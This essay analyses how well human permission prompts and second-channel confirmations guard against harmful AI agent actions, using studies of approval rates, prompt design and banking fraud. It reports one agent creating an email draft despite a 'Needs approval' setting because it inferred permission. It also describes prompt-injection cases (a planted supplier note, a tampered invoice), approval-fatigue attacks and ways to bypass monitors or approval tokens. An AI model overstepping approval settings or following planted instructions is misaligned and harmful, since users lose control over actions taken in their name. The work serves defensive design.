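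Habituation within the session can explain only part of Anthropic's result, though. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have picked up the habit from other software, or they may never have thought of the prompts as something to read.

The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between the testers. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt would appear. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts could have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3% of them, as Claude Code's users do, then a detection rate of 5% is barely better than refusing at random.

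### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had no project of their own at stake, so some of the 910 approvals may have come from people who read and understood a dangerous command but let it run anyway. A programmer would have good reason to stop a command that would wipe the disk on his own laptop, but he might allow it on a machine that a research vendor had set up for a study. On the other hand, people may be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Without a comparison group working on their own projects, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

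It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article but calls them "paid developers" in its chart of the results. The article gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether an ordinary user would have recognized them.

Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, and its most striking evidence is the comparison of 13.6% with 89%. A vendor ran the sessions and the counts add up, so there's no particular reason to doubt them. But Anthropic chose what to test and which commands to use, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment independently.

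Comparing two reviewers also requires their false-alarm rates, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have a detection rate of 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that its automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

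Real sessions offer some support for the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Dangerous actions do get past people working on their own projects. But flagged sessions aren't typical, and users may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. An earlier "always allow" could also have let some of these actions through without a prompt. The 6.3% is a share of flagged sessions, not of dangerous prompts, so it doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions.

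A browser game suggests that many programmers can recognize a dangerous command when they are looking for one, so inability alone may not explain the testers' behaviour. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on a disk.

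Threats were much easier to catch in the game than at work, because players knew it was a test and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. The game had also attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so many players probably knew more than the average user. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything, even though the aim was to refuse some commands.

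If warned players catch about nine in ten obviously destructive commands and unwarned testers catch about one in seven clearly dangerous ones, most of the gap probably comes from whether people are looking for dangerous commands rather than from differences in knowledge.

### What programmers say they do

People's own accounts are less bleak. *Let the Agent Do It?* followed its interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners who use agents. Salerno and colleagues recruited them through industry contacts, Reddit and social media. Eight said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, which left 107 to answer the questions about prompts.

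Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The answers add up to more than 100% because they overlap, and the same person may well read one request carefully and skim the next. On a separate question, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

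The interviews suggest how people come to approve requests without reading them. One practitioner who pays attention to each request before deciding called the process exhausting. Another was quite concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring once the agent kept asking for similar ones. A third approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment. If 47.7% of the testers had read every prompt carefully, and if reading were enough to recognize a clearly dangerous command, nearly half would have refused, but fewer than one in seven did. Practitioners may read more carefully than the testers did. They were describing their own work, where a mistake would have consequences for them, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions probably care more about permissions than most people do.

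People also overestimate their own vigilance. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who handed in a function with a hidden error rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). They were almost as confident when they had missed an error as when they had fixed one. Seeing their results after the first three tasks did not significantly change their confidence in the next three. In a study of everyday users by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), *Are You Sure?*, 75.3% of participants felt confident of spotting problems with AI, but under the weakest warning only 8.6% noticed that an agent was deceiving them.

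Dissanayake and colleagues also asked each programmer to rate how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and this self-report did better than the others. The ratings were of little use for comparing people, who use the scale differently, but they were informative when comparing the same person's work on different tasks. Sixteen participants caught one hidden error and missed another, and they rated themselves on average 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the error.

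This gives some reason to put more trust in the 33.6% of surveyed practitioners who said they had grown less careful. They were comparing themselves with their own past, whereas those who said they read carefully were using a standard nobody else can see. Those reporting a decline may remember their past badly, and the programmers in the experiment were looking back over minutes rather than months. Even so, their answer is probably better evidence than that of the 47.7% who reported careful reading. Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have grown less careful is probably higher.

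### How many approve unread

None of these studies recorded whether people read a permission prompt, and it's not obvious how one would. Dissanayake and colleagues had programmers wear eye-tracking glasses, but eye movements didn't reliably distinguish those who found an error from those who missed it. Time without typing was a better indicator, though a person who isn't typing may be reading or thinking about something unrelated.

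At most 86.4% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command without reading it, because only 86.4% approved it at all. The results of Wauters's game allow a rough estimate of the actual share. Assume that testers who read the command had the same chance of recognizing the danger as Wauters's players, between 66.3% (all threats) and 88.3% (obviously destructive commands), and that everyone who recognized it refused. Between 15% and 21% of the testers would then have to have read the command to produce the 13.6% detection rate, and the other 79% to 85% would have approved it without reading.

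That estimate of how many testers didn't read the prompt is probably too high. The players were expecting threats and may have been more expert, so a tester who read the command was probably less likely than a player to recognize the danger. Some testers may also have recognized it and decided that it didn't matter on a borrowed machine. In either case, more of them read the prompt than the calculation assumes. It seems safe to conclude that many of the testers, and quite possibly most, weren't reading, but there is little evidence for a more exact figure.

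The only evidence on programmers in their ordinary work is that 20.6% say they approve by default. This figure is best read as a minimum for that group of volunteers, since people have more reason to hide a bad habit than to claim one falsely. The 97% approval rate can't narrow the estimate, for the reasons given above. An agent's developer could easily find out more by occasionally planting a harmless test prompt in real sessions, as some companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, although users might object to being tested without notice.

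No figure exists for how often people approve actions without reading them when an agent shops, handles email or pays bills for them. These people get fewer prompts than programmers do, and "Pay $50.00 to ExampleCorp" is much easier to understand than a line of shell commands, so they may well read a larger share of their prompts. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants almost always examined an agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm, for example before placing an order. But researchers were observing them during the study sessions, and someone can examine an order without noticing that the price or the seller has changed. There is also no figure for people who approve an agent's request from a phone notification while they are busy with something else.

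## Whether fewer or fuller prompts lead to better decisions

Krol and colleagues suggested requiring tokens only for payments above a certain amount, to spare customers work. Most of their participants wanted fewer steps and nothing to carry. The suggestion doesn't depend on customers checking payments more carefully when they use the token less often, because the code keeps out a thief either way.

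An agent's prompt helps only if the user makes a good decision. Sending fewer prompts might leave him more attention for each one, or each prompt could include more of what he needs to know. Experiments from 2026 support fuller prompts more than fewer prompts, but fuller prompts take so long to read that an agent can't send many of them.

### What fewer prompts would have to achieve

When an agent stops asking about some actions, any dangerous ones among them will run unless something else stops them. Let *c* be the share of dangerous actions that still trigger a prompt, and *d* the user's detection rate on those prompts. The user stops a share *c* × *d* of all dangerous actions. If the agent used to ask about everything, cutting prompts makes the user safer only if *d* rises by a factor of more than 1/*c*. For example, if the agent still asks about 80% of dangerous actions, the detection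 rate must rise by more than a quarter, such as from 20% to above 25%.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulates this trade-off with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until he has answered a certain number of prompts. After that, his chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each prompt, to a minimum of 20%. If he can handle 25 prompts before tiring, he catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th prompt and only 20% from the 65th. Turan tested this reviewer on 125 actions, most of them risky. When he had to review all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When he had to review 64% of the 125 actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

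An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, if the software asks for approval of 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it asks for approval of 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

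The simulation shows only that asking about everything could be worse than asking about some things. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumed decline, which nobody has fitted to real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also far too optimistic. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, and their detection rate fell from there. If they are typical, sending fewer prompts would at best keep users at that low starting rate.

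### Eighteen prompts or ten

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a version of this question with 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands, during which it proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the tasks it had been given, and the other seven went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

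One group approved or denied all 18 actions. A second group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For the third group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight of the required actions run and left the other ten to the user, including all seven excess ones.

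| | Asked every time | Own standing rules | Model reviews first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 35 | 44 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% | 53.9% |
| Excess actions approved, of those shown | 40.3% | 66.8% | 46.1% |
| Seconds per prompt | 7.9 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants with rules also blocked a smaller share of excess actions. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1). Of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group, only 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw.

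The approval rate is high partly because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, which left more permissive people to answer them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison of blocked actions includes everything that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who chose "ask" felt they had already taken a precaution, but Yan leaves their reasons to later research.

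These results don't establish whether fewer prompts make people more careful. The participants with standing rules saw fewer prompts, but they also made some decisions in advance, for broad categories, and their own rules determined which prompts they saw. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, although the gap was similar in the original randomized sample. Most importantly, 10.9 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes is not rare, whereas the bank customers who kept diaries needed a code only about once in six days.

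The group with the reviewing model is a closer test. Its members saw the same seven excess actions as the people asked every time, but with only three routine prompts among them instead of 11. They spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, though this may be because excess actions take longer to think about. Even so, they approved 46.1% of the excess actions, slightly more than the 40.3% in the group asked every time. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement the third premise predicts.

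Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Among the people asked every time, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the approval rates are 32% for people asked every time, 40% with the reviewing model and 61% with standing rules, so the pattern remains. Also, no real money or messages were at stake. But many approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a certain action and later got a prompt for it under an "ask" rule. The participant approved the action in 24 of those cases.

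Participants' ratings of how much control they had didn't differ reliably between the groups. A company that chose between these designs based on user satisfaction would have missed the difference in what people approved.

### Spelling out the consequence

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. The user can't see the problem however carefully he reads this prompt, because the agent caused it several steps earlier.

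This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The second and third designs each added information to the one before. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action.

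| What the prompt contained | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

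In the invoice case, the fullest prompt quotes the user's original restriction. Just above the buttons, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the action with the restriction.

Approvals of malicious requests fell from 55.0% with the bare prompt to 24.2% with the fullest one. With 20 people per design, the size of the effect is imprecise, but a 31-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding facts accounted for most of the drop, 22.5 points. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence improves on a plain log of the same facts. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a series of steps, participants approved seven of 30 with both of these designs.

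*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that rearranging facts improves decisions. In its last experiment, people looked for errors in an agent's answers to questions, using a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Compared with an older display that already listed the agent's steps, the new one helped them find errors faster and feel more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Together, the two studies suggest that a prompt improves decisions mainly by supplying a fact the user lacked, while a better layout mostly saves time.

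Fuller prompts also increase workload. Hossain and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they feel they performed. The "raw" score used here is the unweighted average of the six ratings. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more workload.

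The workload score rose from 27.3 with the bare prompt to 43.0 with the fullest one. Because the score is an average, the same increase could come from every rating rising by about 16 points, or from mental demand, time pressure and effort each rising by about 31 while the others stayed the same. Participants filled in the questionnaire once, after a session of about 20 minutes, so it reflects a run of decisions rather than a single prompt that interrupts other work. No score marks the point at which workload becomes too high, so the comparison between designs is more informative than either score alone.

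The experiment probably overstates how well all four designs work, because half the requests were malicious and participants could soon learn to expect trouble. With the fullest prompt, people also refused 14.2% of harmless requests, up from 8.3%, and this problem would grow in ordinary use. If one request in 500 were dangerous and the experiment's refusal rates carried over, the fullest prompt would lead users to refuse, on average, 29 more harmless requests and 0.3 more dangerous ones out of every 500.

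### Fifty-five minutes a day

At 33 seconds each, 100 full prompts a day take 55 minutes, and five take under three minutes. 100 bare prompts take 27 minutes at the median of 16.3 seconds. These totals are probably too low for people who read the prompts, because a median gives little weight to the occasional prompt that takes several minutes. They also exclude the time needed to get back to other work.

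The benefit of this time depends on how many of the prompts are about dangerous actions. Suppose again that one action in 500 is dangerous and that the agent asks about 100 a day, so a dangerous one comes up every five days. Replacing bare prompts with full ones adds about 17 seconds to each, or two hours and 21 minutes over the five days. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, the user stops about 0.31 more dangerous actions in that period. He therefore spends more than seven and a half extra hours reading for each additional dangerous action he stops.

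If the agent asks only five times a day but the dangerous action is always among the 25 prompts of those five days, the same improvement takes seven extra minutes of reading, or about 23 minutes for each additional dangerous action stopped. Hardly anyone would keep up the first routine for long, even if preventing the deletion of a single database would justify the time. The second is realistic if the agent's software can identify which actions belong in the 25.

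The recommendation in the third premise is therefore better supported than its prediction. If prompts are infrequent, people have time to read ones that contain enough information to decide on. But none of these experiments shows that people who get fewer prompts make better decisions about the same prompt. Testing that would take a study lasting weeks, in which some users got a prompt every few days, others got dozens a day, and both groups got the same planted requests.

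### Choosing what to ask about

A bank can require confirmation for payments above a set amount. Deleting a folder or emailing a customer involves no amount, so agent developers have to sort actions by kind. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, lets agents read data without approval and requires one person's approval for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions of data and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people. The sorting can also depend on circumstances, such as the time of day or recent anomalies.

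AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision about an action's risk level. An AI model that reads the same web pages and emails as the agent could be misled by the same planted text and class a dangerous action as low-risk, so the user would never see a prompt. However, a fixed rule covers only what its author thought of. It can catch every email to an outsider, but it would treat report.csv in the invoice example like any other attachment unless someone had also recorded where the contents came from.

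AWS's general test is to pause only where human judgement changes the outcome. By that test, a prompt to run a script whose contents the user can't see is nearly useless, however dangerous the script. Asking the user is most useful when the answer depends on what he wants, such as whether an auditor may see raw figures or whether a hotel is worth the extra money. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The practitioners in that study also cared whether an action could be undone. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This would reserve full prompts for actions that can't be undone.

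Asking more often sometimes saves time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies long tasks in which one mistake spoils the steps that follow. If the user checks only at the end and finds something wrong, they have to search the history for the first error, correct it and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. An earlier check takes a little time but shortens the search and the repair. The paper's model calculates the expected time for every possible placement of checks and picks the quickest.

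In one example with five steps, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two right, 90% for the third and 85% for each of the last two, so it completes all five correctly only 32% of the time. Once the user has verified the first step, the model schedules checks after the second step, after the third and at the end, so checks cluster where the agent is least reliable. In a simulated environment with 48 participants, this approach took 13.54% less time than checking only at the end, and 39 people preferred it.

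The model is limited for high-stakes actions because it minimizes time and assumes that a user who checks will notice an error and that the agent can redo any step. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. An agent can't fix a payment that has reached the wrong person by redoing it, so the user has to check before the payment is made, even when the model's schedule would save time by checking later.

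Many developers would reply that people needn't see routine actions at all, because automated review can handle them. Microsoft, for example, argued in a US government consultation that agents should pass only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this. They built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and compares a proposed action with the user's restriction. When the monitor could block actions by itself, one agent carried out unauthorized actions in six of 120 attacks instead of 52, and another in seven instead of 58. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

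That monitor had a complete and trustworthy record of what the agents did. When parts of the record were missing, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Hossain and colleagues propose sending a person the cases the monitor can't decide and pointing out the missing evidence. This is sensible, but it gives people the hardest cases, so they can't be expected to do as well on these as they did in the experiment.

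Evidence for automated review in real products is also strong, though it comes largely from the companies that sell those products. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts but would like more independent confirmation. He doubts that any reviewer could recognize a malicious software package when installing it looks like a normal step in running tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which protects the user even if no one spots the attack.

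*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a statistical method for deciding which outputs of an AI system to accept and which to send to an expert. It calls the expert as rarely as possible while keeping the share of errors that nobody audits below a limit the user sets. The guarantee doesn't cover errors that the expert sees and approves. Suppose the limit is 5% and the expert misses 24% of the errors he sees, as people did with the fullest prompt. About 28% of errors would still get through, 5% because nobody audited them and 23% because the expert missed them. Sending the expert every case would only lower the total to 24%.

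### Approvals that can be reused

One approval can also cover later actions of the same kind. The usual "Always allow" button is often too broad, because it approves a tool regardless of how the agent uses it. A user who clicks it to let an agent search the sales folder for a price list may also have let the agent search his entire home directory, including any passwords stored there.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that attaches limits to each approval. It records where an action gets its data, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. A later action runs without a prompt only if it stays within the approved limits on all four. Otherwise the user gets a new prompt, with choices such as "this file only" or "the whole folder".

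The researchers replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their definition, 291 calls went beyond what the developer had approved, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. That averages between five and six justified prompts per session of about 29 calls. A standing approval for the whole tool caught none of the 291, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. Auto mode screens for dangerous actions, and a call can go beyond an earlier approval without being dangerous, so its low count doesn't necessarily mean it misses dangerous ones.

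In a separate experiment, 16 people used both ConLeash and ordinary buttons. They chose "Always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a new prompt because earlier approvals covered them. Before the experiment, only three of the 16 had said they read prompts carefully, and 13 had said they used "Always allow" just to dismiss them. Limits are especially useful for such people, because a careless click then gives access to one folder rather than the whole disk. But these figures show only which buttons people chose, not whether they refused a request that crossed a limit. Yan's participants approved most of the excess actions that their own "ask" rules referred to them, so a new prompt at the limit may not stop many such actions.

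In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) go further and predict what the user would decide. They asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in a range of imagined situations, then trained a system on each person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, rising to 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were counted. Without any earlier answers from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%.

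Even the confident predictions were wrong about once in 18 times, which may be tolerable for a calendar but not for a passport number. It is also unclear which decisions such a system should learn from. Yan found that people's answers to imagined situations can differ from what they approve when an agent asks. But a system trained on real approvals would learn from careless clicks as well as considered ones, and then repeat them without asking.

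Users therefore need to be able to withdraw an approval. AWS advises developers to limit each standing approval to a specific command, pattern of inputs or resource, and to make it revocable. High-risk actions should either be ineligible for standing approval or need fresh approval at set intervals. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

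Commercial agents generally did better, but they had gaps. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder. In the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval", but the agent still created an email draft without asking. Its stated reason was that it had inferred permission from their request. A user with that setting could reasonably believe that nothing would happen without his approval, and he would see no prompt when something did.

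## What a second channel adds and what it leaves to the user

The fourth premise is that a second channel protects an agent's user as a bank's confirmation protects its customer. This holds only if an attacker can't approve an action in the user's place and the user refuses bad actions. Moving the prompt to a separate phone makes it much harder for an attacker to approve an action, but it helps the user refuse bad ones only if the phone shows the right details and the user checks them.

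### When two channels are independent

Two channels are independent against a particular attack if controlling one doesn't give the attacker control of the other. A laptop and a phone are independent against malware that infects only laptops, but not against a thief who takes a bag containing both.

An agent that operates a phone breaks NIST's rule against leaks between two channels on one device if it can read and tap the notification about its own action. The same phone can be a second channel for an agent on a laptop or a remote server. A fingerprint or face check, such as the one in ChatGPT Wallet, makes it harder for an agent on the phone to approve its own requests because the agent can't supply the user's fingerprint or face.

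Email raises a similar problem. NIST doesn't accept it as a second channel for logins, but Auth0 lets developers turn it on for agents' requests. Auth0 recommends phone notifications instead because email is more open to phishing. The user follows a link in the email and approves the action in a browser. Many agents can read their user's email, and some can operate a browser in which the user is already logged in. An agent with both kinds of access might be able to open the link and approve its own request.

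### Four ways for a payment to go wrong

Suppose an agent reads an invoice that someone has tampered with and prepares a payment to the attacker's account. The invoice has misled the model, but the surrounding software still works, so the software halts the payment and shows a confirmation prompt. Sending that prompt to a phone helps only if the agent could otherwise confirm the payment itself, as a browser agent might when the confirmation button is on a page it is operating. The phone wouldn't correct the account number, so the user still has to notice that it is wrong.

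An infected computer is a better reason to use a second channel. Schneier (2012), in *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication*, discusses malware in the browser that changes both what the customer sees and what she sends. She enters a payment to her landlord, and the malware sends the bank a different one while her screen still shows the landlord. A code at login doesn't stop this, because the customer herself logged in. Schneier's remedy is to "authenticate the transaction, not the person". A prompt on the infected computer wouldn't help, because the malware could change its text or press the button, but a clean phone can show the payment the bank received.

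Attackers can infect the phone as well. *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) describes Eurograbber, a 2012 attack that took more than €36 million from 30,000 customers of European banks. Malware on the customer's computer asked for details of her phone, supposedly to install security software, and the attackers then infected the phone. When the malware on the computer created a false payment, the malware on the phone intercepted the bank's text message and passed on the code without the customer seeing anything.

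In the third case, the attacker steals a session. After a login, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in from page to page. Someone who copies the cookie can continue the session on another computer. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* reports attacks in which the stolen session had already passed the second check, so a second channel that the service uses only at login doesn't stop the thief. Using it to confirm every high-stakes action is a serious obstacle, because when the thief requests a payment, the approval request goes to the real user's phone.

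A second channel helps inattentive users least. A user who approves everything on his laptop can do the same on his phone. Researchers studied this problem with bank customers almost two decades ago.

### Copying the code without checking the account

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) tested a method that many banks used at the time. They built a simulated online bank at Queensland University of Technology and asked 92 people to act as its customers. Each participant entered a payment on a computer, and the bank sent a text message with a code and the payment details it had received. The participant was supposed to check the details and, if they were right, copy the code into the website.

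In some transactions the researchers altered the account number, as malware in the browser would. The university's announcement, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), calls an attack "obvious" if it changed five or more digits and "stealthy" if it changed only one. Obvious attacks succeeded 21% of the time and stealthy ones 61%. If each participant faced one attack of each kind, the sampling error is about eight to ten percentage points either way.

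The 21% figure is more relevant to real fraud, because a criminal would rarely control an account that differs from the right one by a single digit. Real customers may do better than the participants, who had no money of their own at stake. They could also do worse, because they may have been paying bills this way for years, while participants checked only a few payments in one session.

The second channel worked correctly in every one of these attacks, since the text message showed the altered account number. But participants needed only the code to finish the payment, and they could copy it without reading the account number beside it. A bank that receives the right code knows that someone read it from the customer's phone, but may wrongly conclude that she checked the payment.

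*Display Security for Online Transactions*, a 2010 follow-up by Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, points out that banks would normally hold customers responsible for losses from payments confirmed with a code. It calls this unreasonable if a significant share of customers can't use the method correctly.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick tried to make the details harder to overlook. They simulated two small devices that plug into a computer, show a payment and have buttons to accept or decline it. One also read the account number and amount aloud. Ten students confirmed five payments with the silent device and then five with the speaking one. One payment in each set had a single altered digit. In a larger online experiment, each person used only one of the devices, and the number of altered digits varied.

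| Experiment | How people saw the details | What changed in the account number | Share who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlZomai and colleagues | Text message with a code | Five or more digits | 21% |
| The same | Text message with a code | One digit | 61% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 10 students | Display | One digit | 70% |
| The same | Display and speech | One digit | 40% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, online | Display | Varied | 88% |
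| The same | Display and speech | Varied | 67% |

Speech seems to help, though the students always used the speaking device second and may have become more alert by then. The online results are rough. The researchers kept only 413 of 2,249 submissions, mostly because people had entered payments wrongly or rejected all five, and they suspect that many of the remaining participants accepted everything without reading it to collect their fee. Even so, the 12% who noticed a change on the silent device are close to the 13.6% of Anthropic's hired testers who refused a dangerous command. People paid to finish a task seem to check little, whether they are shown an account number or a shell command.

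Alzomai and colleagues proposed having the phone check the payment details. The customer photographs the payment on her computer screen, and software on the phone compares the photo with the bank's text message. In a test of the photographing step, 12 people made 60 attempts in total, and the software read the details correctly in 49 of them.

Comparing the payment details across channels could help a customer who typed the payment herself, but it would do little for an agent's user. If a tampered invoice has misled the agent, the same wrong account number appears on the laptop, in the bank's records and on the phone. The user, who didn't enter the payee himself, has to find the correct account number somewhere else before he can check the one shown.

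Alhanahnah and Chadwick preferred Sm@rt TAN-plus, a device from German banks on which the customer retypes the payment details. If these don't match the payment the bank received, the bank rejects the device's code. A customer's mistake therefore normally stops the payment, whereas a mistake with an accept button lets it through.

### How an agent asks on another device

Auth0 uses the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard for agents' requests. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines it for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online identity. WorkOS's *How to add human approval to async AI agent actions* (2026) mistakenly calls CIBA "RFC 9126", which is a different standard, Pushed Authorization Requests. The mistake matters in practice because WorkOS's checklist tells developers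 to verify that their system supports RFC 9126, which it could do without supporting CIBA.

CIBA wasn't designed for AI. Fernandez and colleagues give the examples of a call-centre worker authenticating a caller, a bank teller with a customer at the counter, and a shopper approving a payment at the till with her phone. In each case, a company's system starts the request and the caller, customer or shopper answers on their own device.

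1. **Request.** The agent's server identifies itself to an authorization server, which manages what the agent may do on the user's behalf. It names the user and the kind of access it wants, and can add a short message for him.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The authorization server returns a long random identifier for the request and a time limit, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example.
3. **Notification.** The authorization server contacts the user, typically on his phone, and checks his identity.
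4. **Details.** The phone shows the message. If the developer has used an optional extension for structured details, it can also show fields such as the amount and the payee.
5. **Decision.** The user approves or denies the request.
6. **Access token.** If he approves, the authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent's server presents to the shop or bank as proof of permission. It has nothing to do with a hardware token.

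The agent's server usually polls for the access token, waiting five seconds between attempts unless the authorization server sets another interval. The authorization server can instead notify the agent's server when the user has decided, or send it the token. The request's identifier works only once. If the user refuses or the time runs out, the agent's server gets an error.

This arrangement protects the user because the agent never handles the approval. Even if a malicious web page manipulates a model into requesting a payment, the page can't supply the user's approval to the authorization server.

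The protection fails if the agent can perform the action some other way. In WorkOS's sample code, a function in the agent's software rates the risk of each action. High-risk actions go to the user, and the rest run with an access token that the agent already holds. If the payment service also accepts that token, an attacker who controls the agent's software can skip the approval request. WorkOS writes that "no token issues without a real human response on a real device". That is true of access tokens issued through CIBA, but not of the one the agent started with. The payment service therefore has to require an access token from an approved request.

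### Who writes the message

In AlZomai's experiment, the bank based the text message on the payment it had received. If an attacker altered the payment, the message showed the altered version, so an attentive customer could catch the fraud. With CIBA, the agent's server writes the message.

The specification recommends that this message be short, such as a random code, and that both devices display it. A shopper who sees "W4SCT" on the till and on her phone can tell that the request on her phone belongs to her purchase. Vendors of agent software instead use the field to describe the action, as in WorkOS's example, "Approve refund of $240 to order #8821". The Australian identity service ConnectID (2026) likewise requires a human-readable statement of purpose there. A description is more useful to an agent's user than a random code, but it comes from the agent's side, which the user is supposed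 to be checking.

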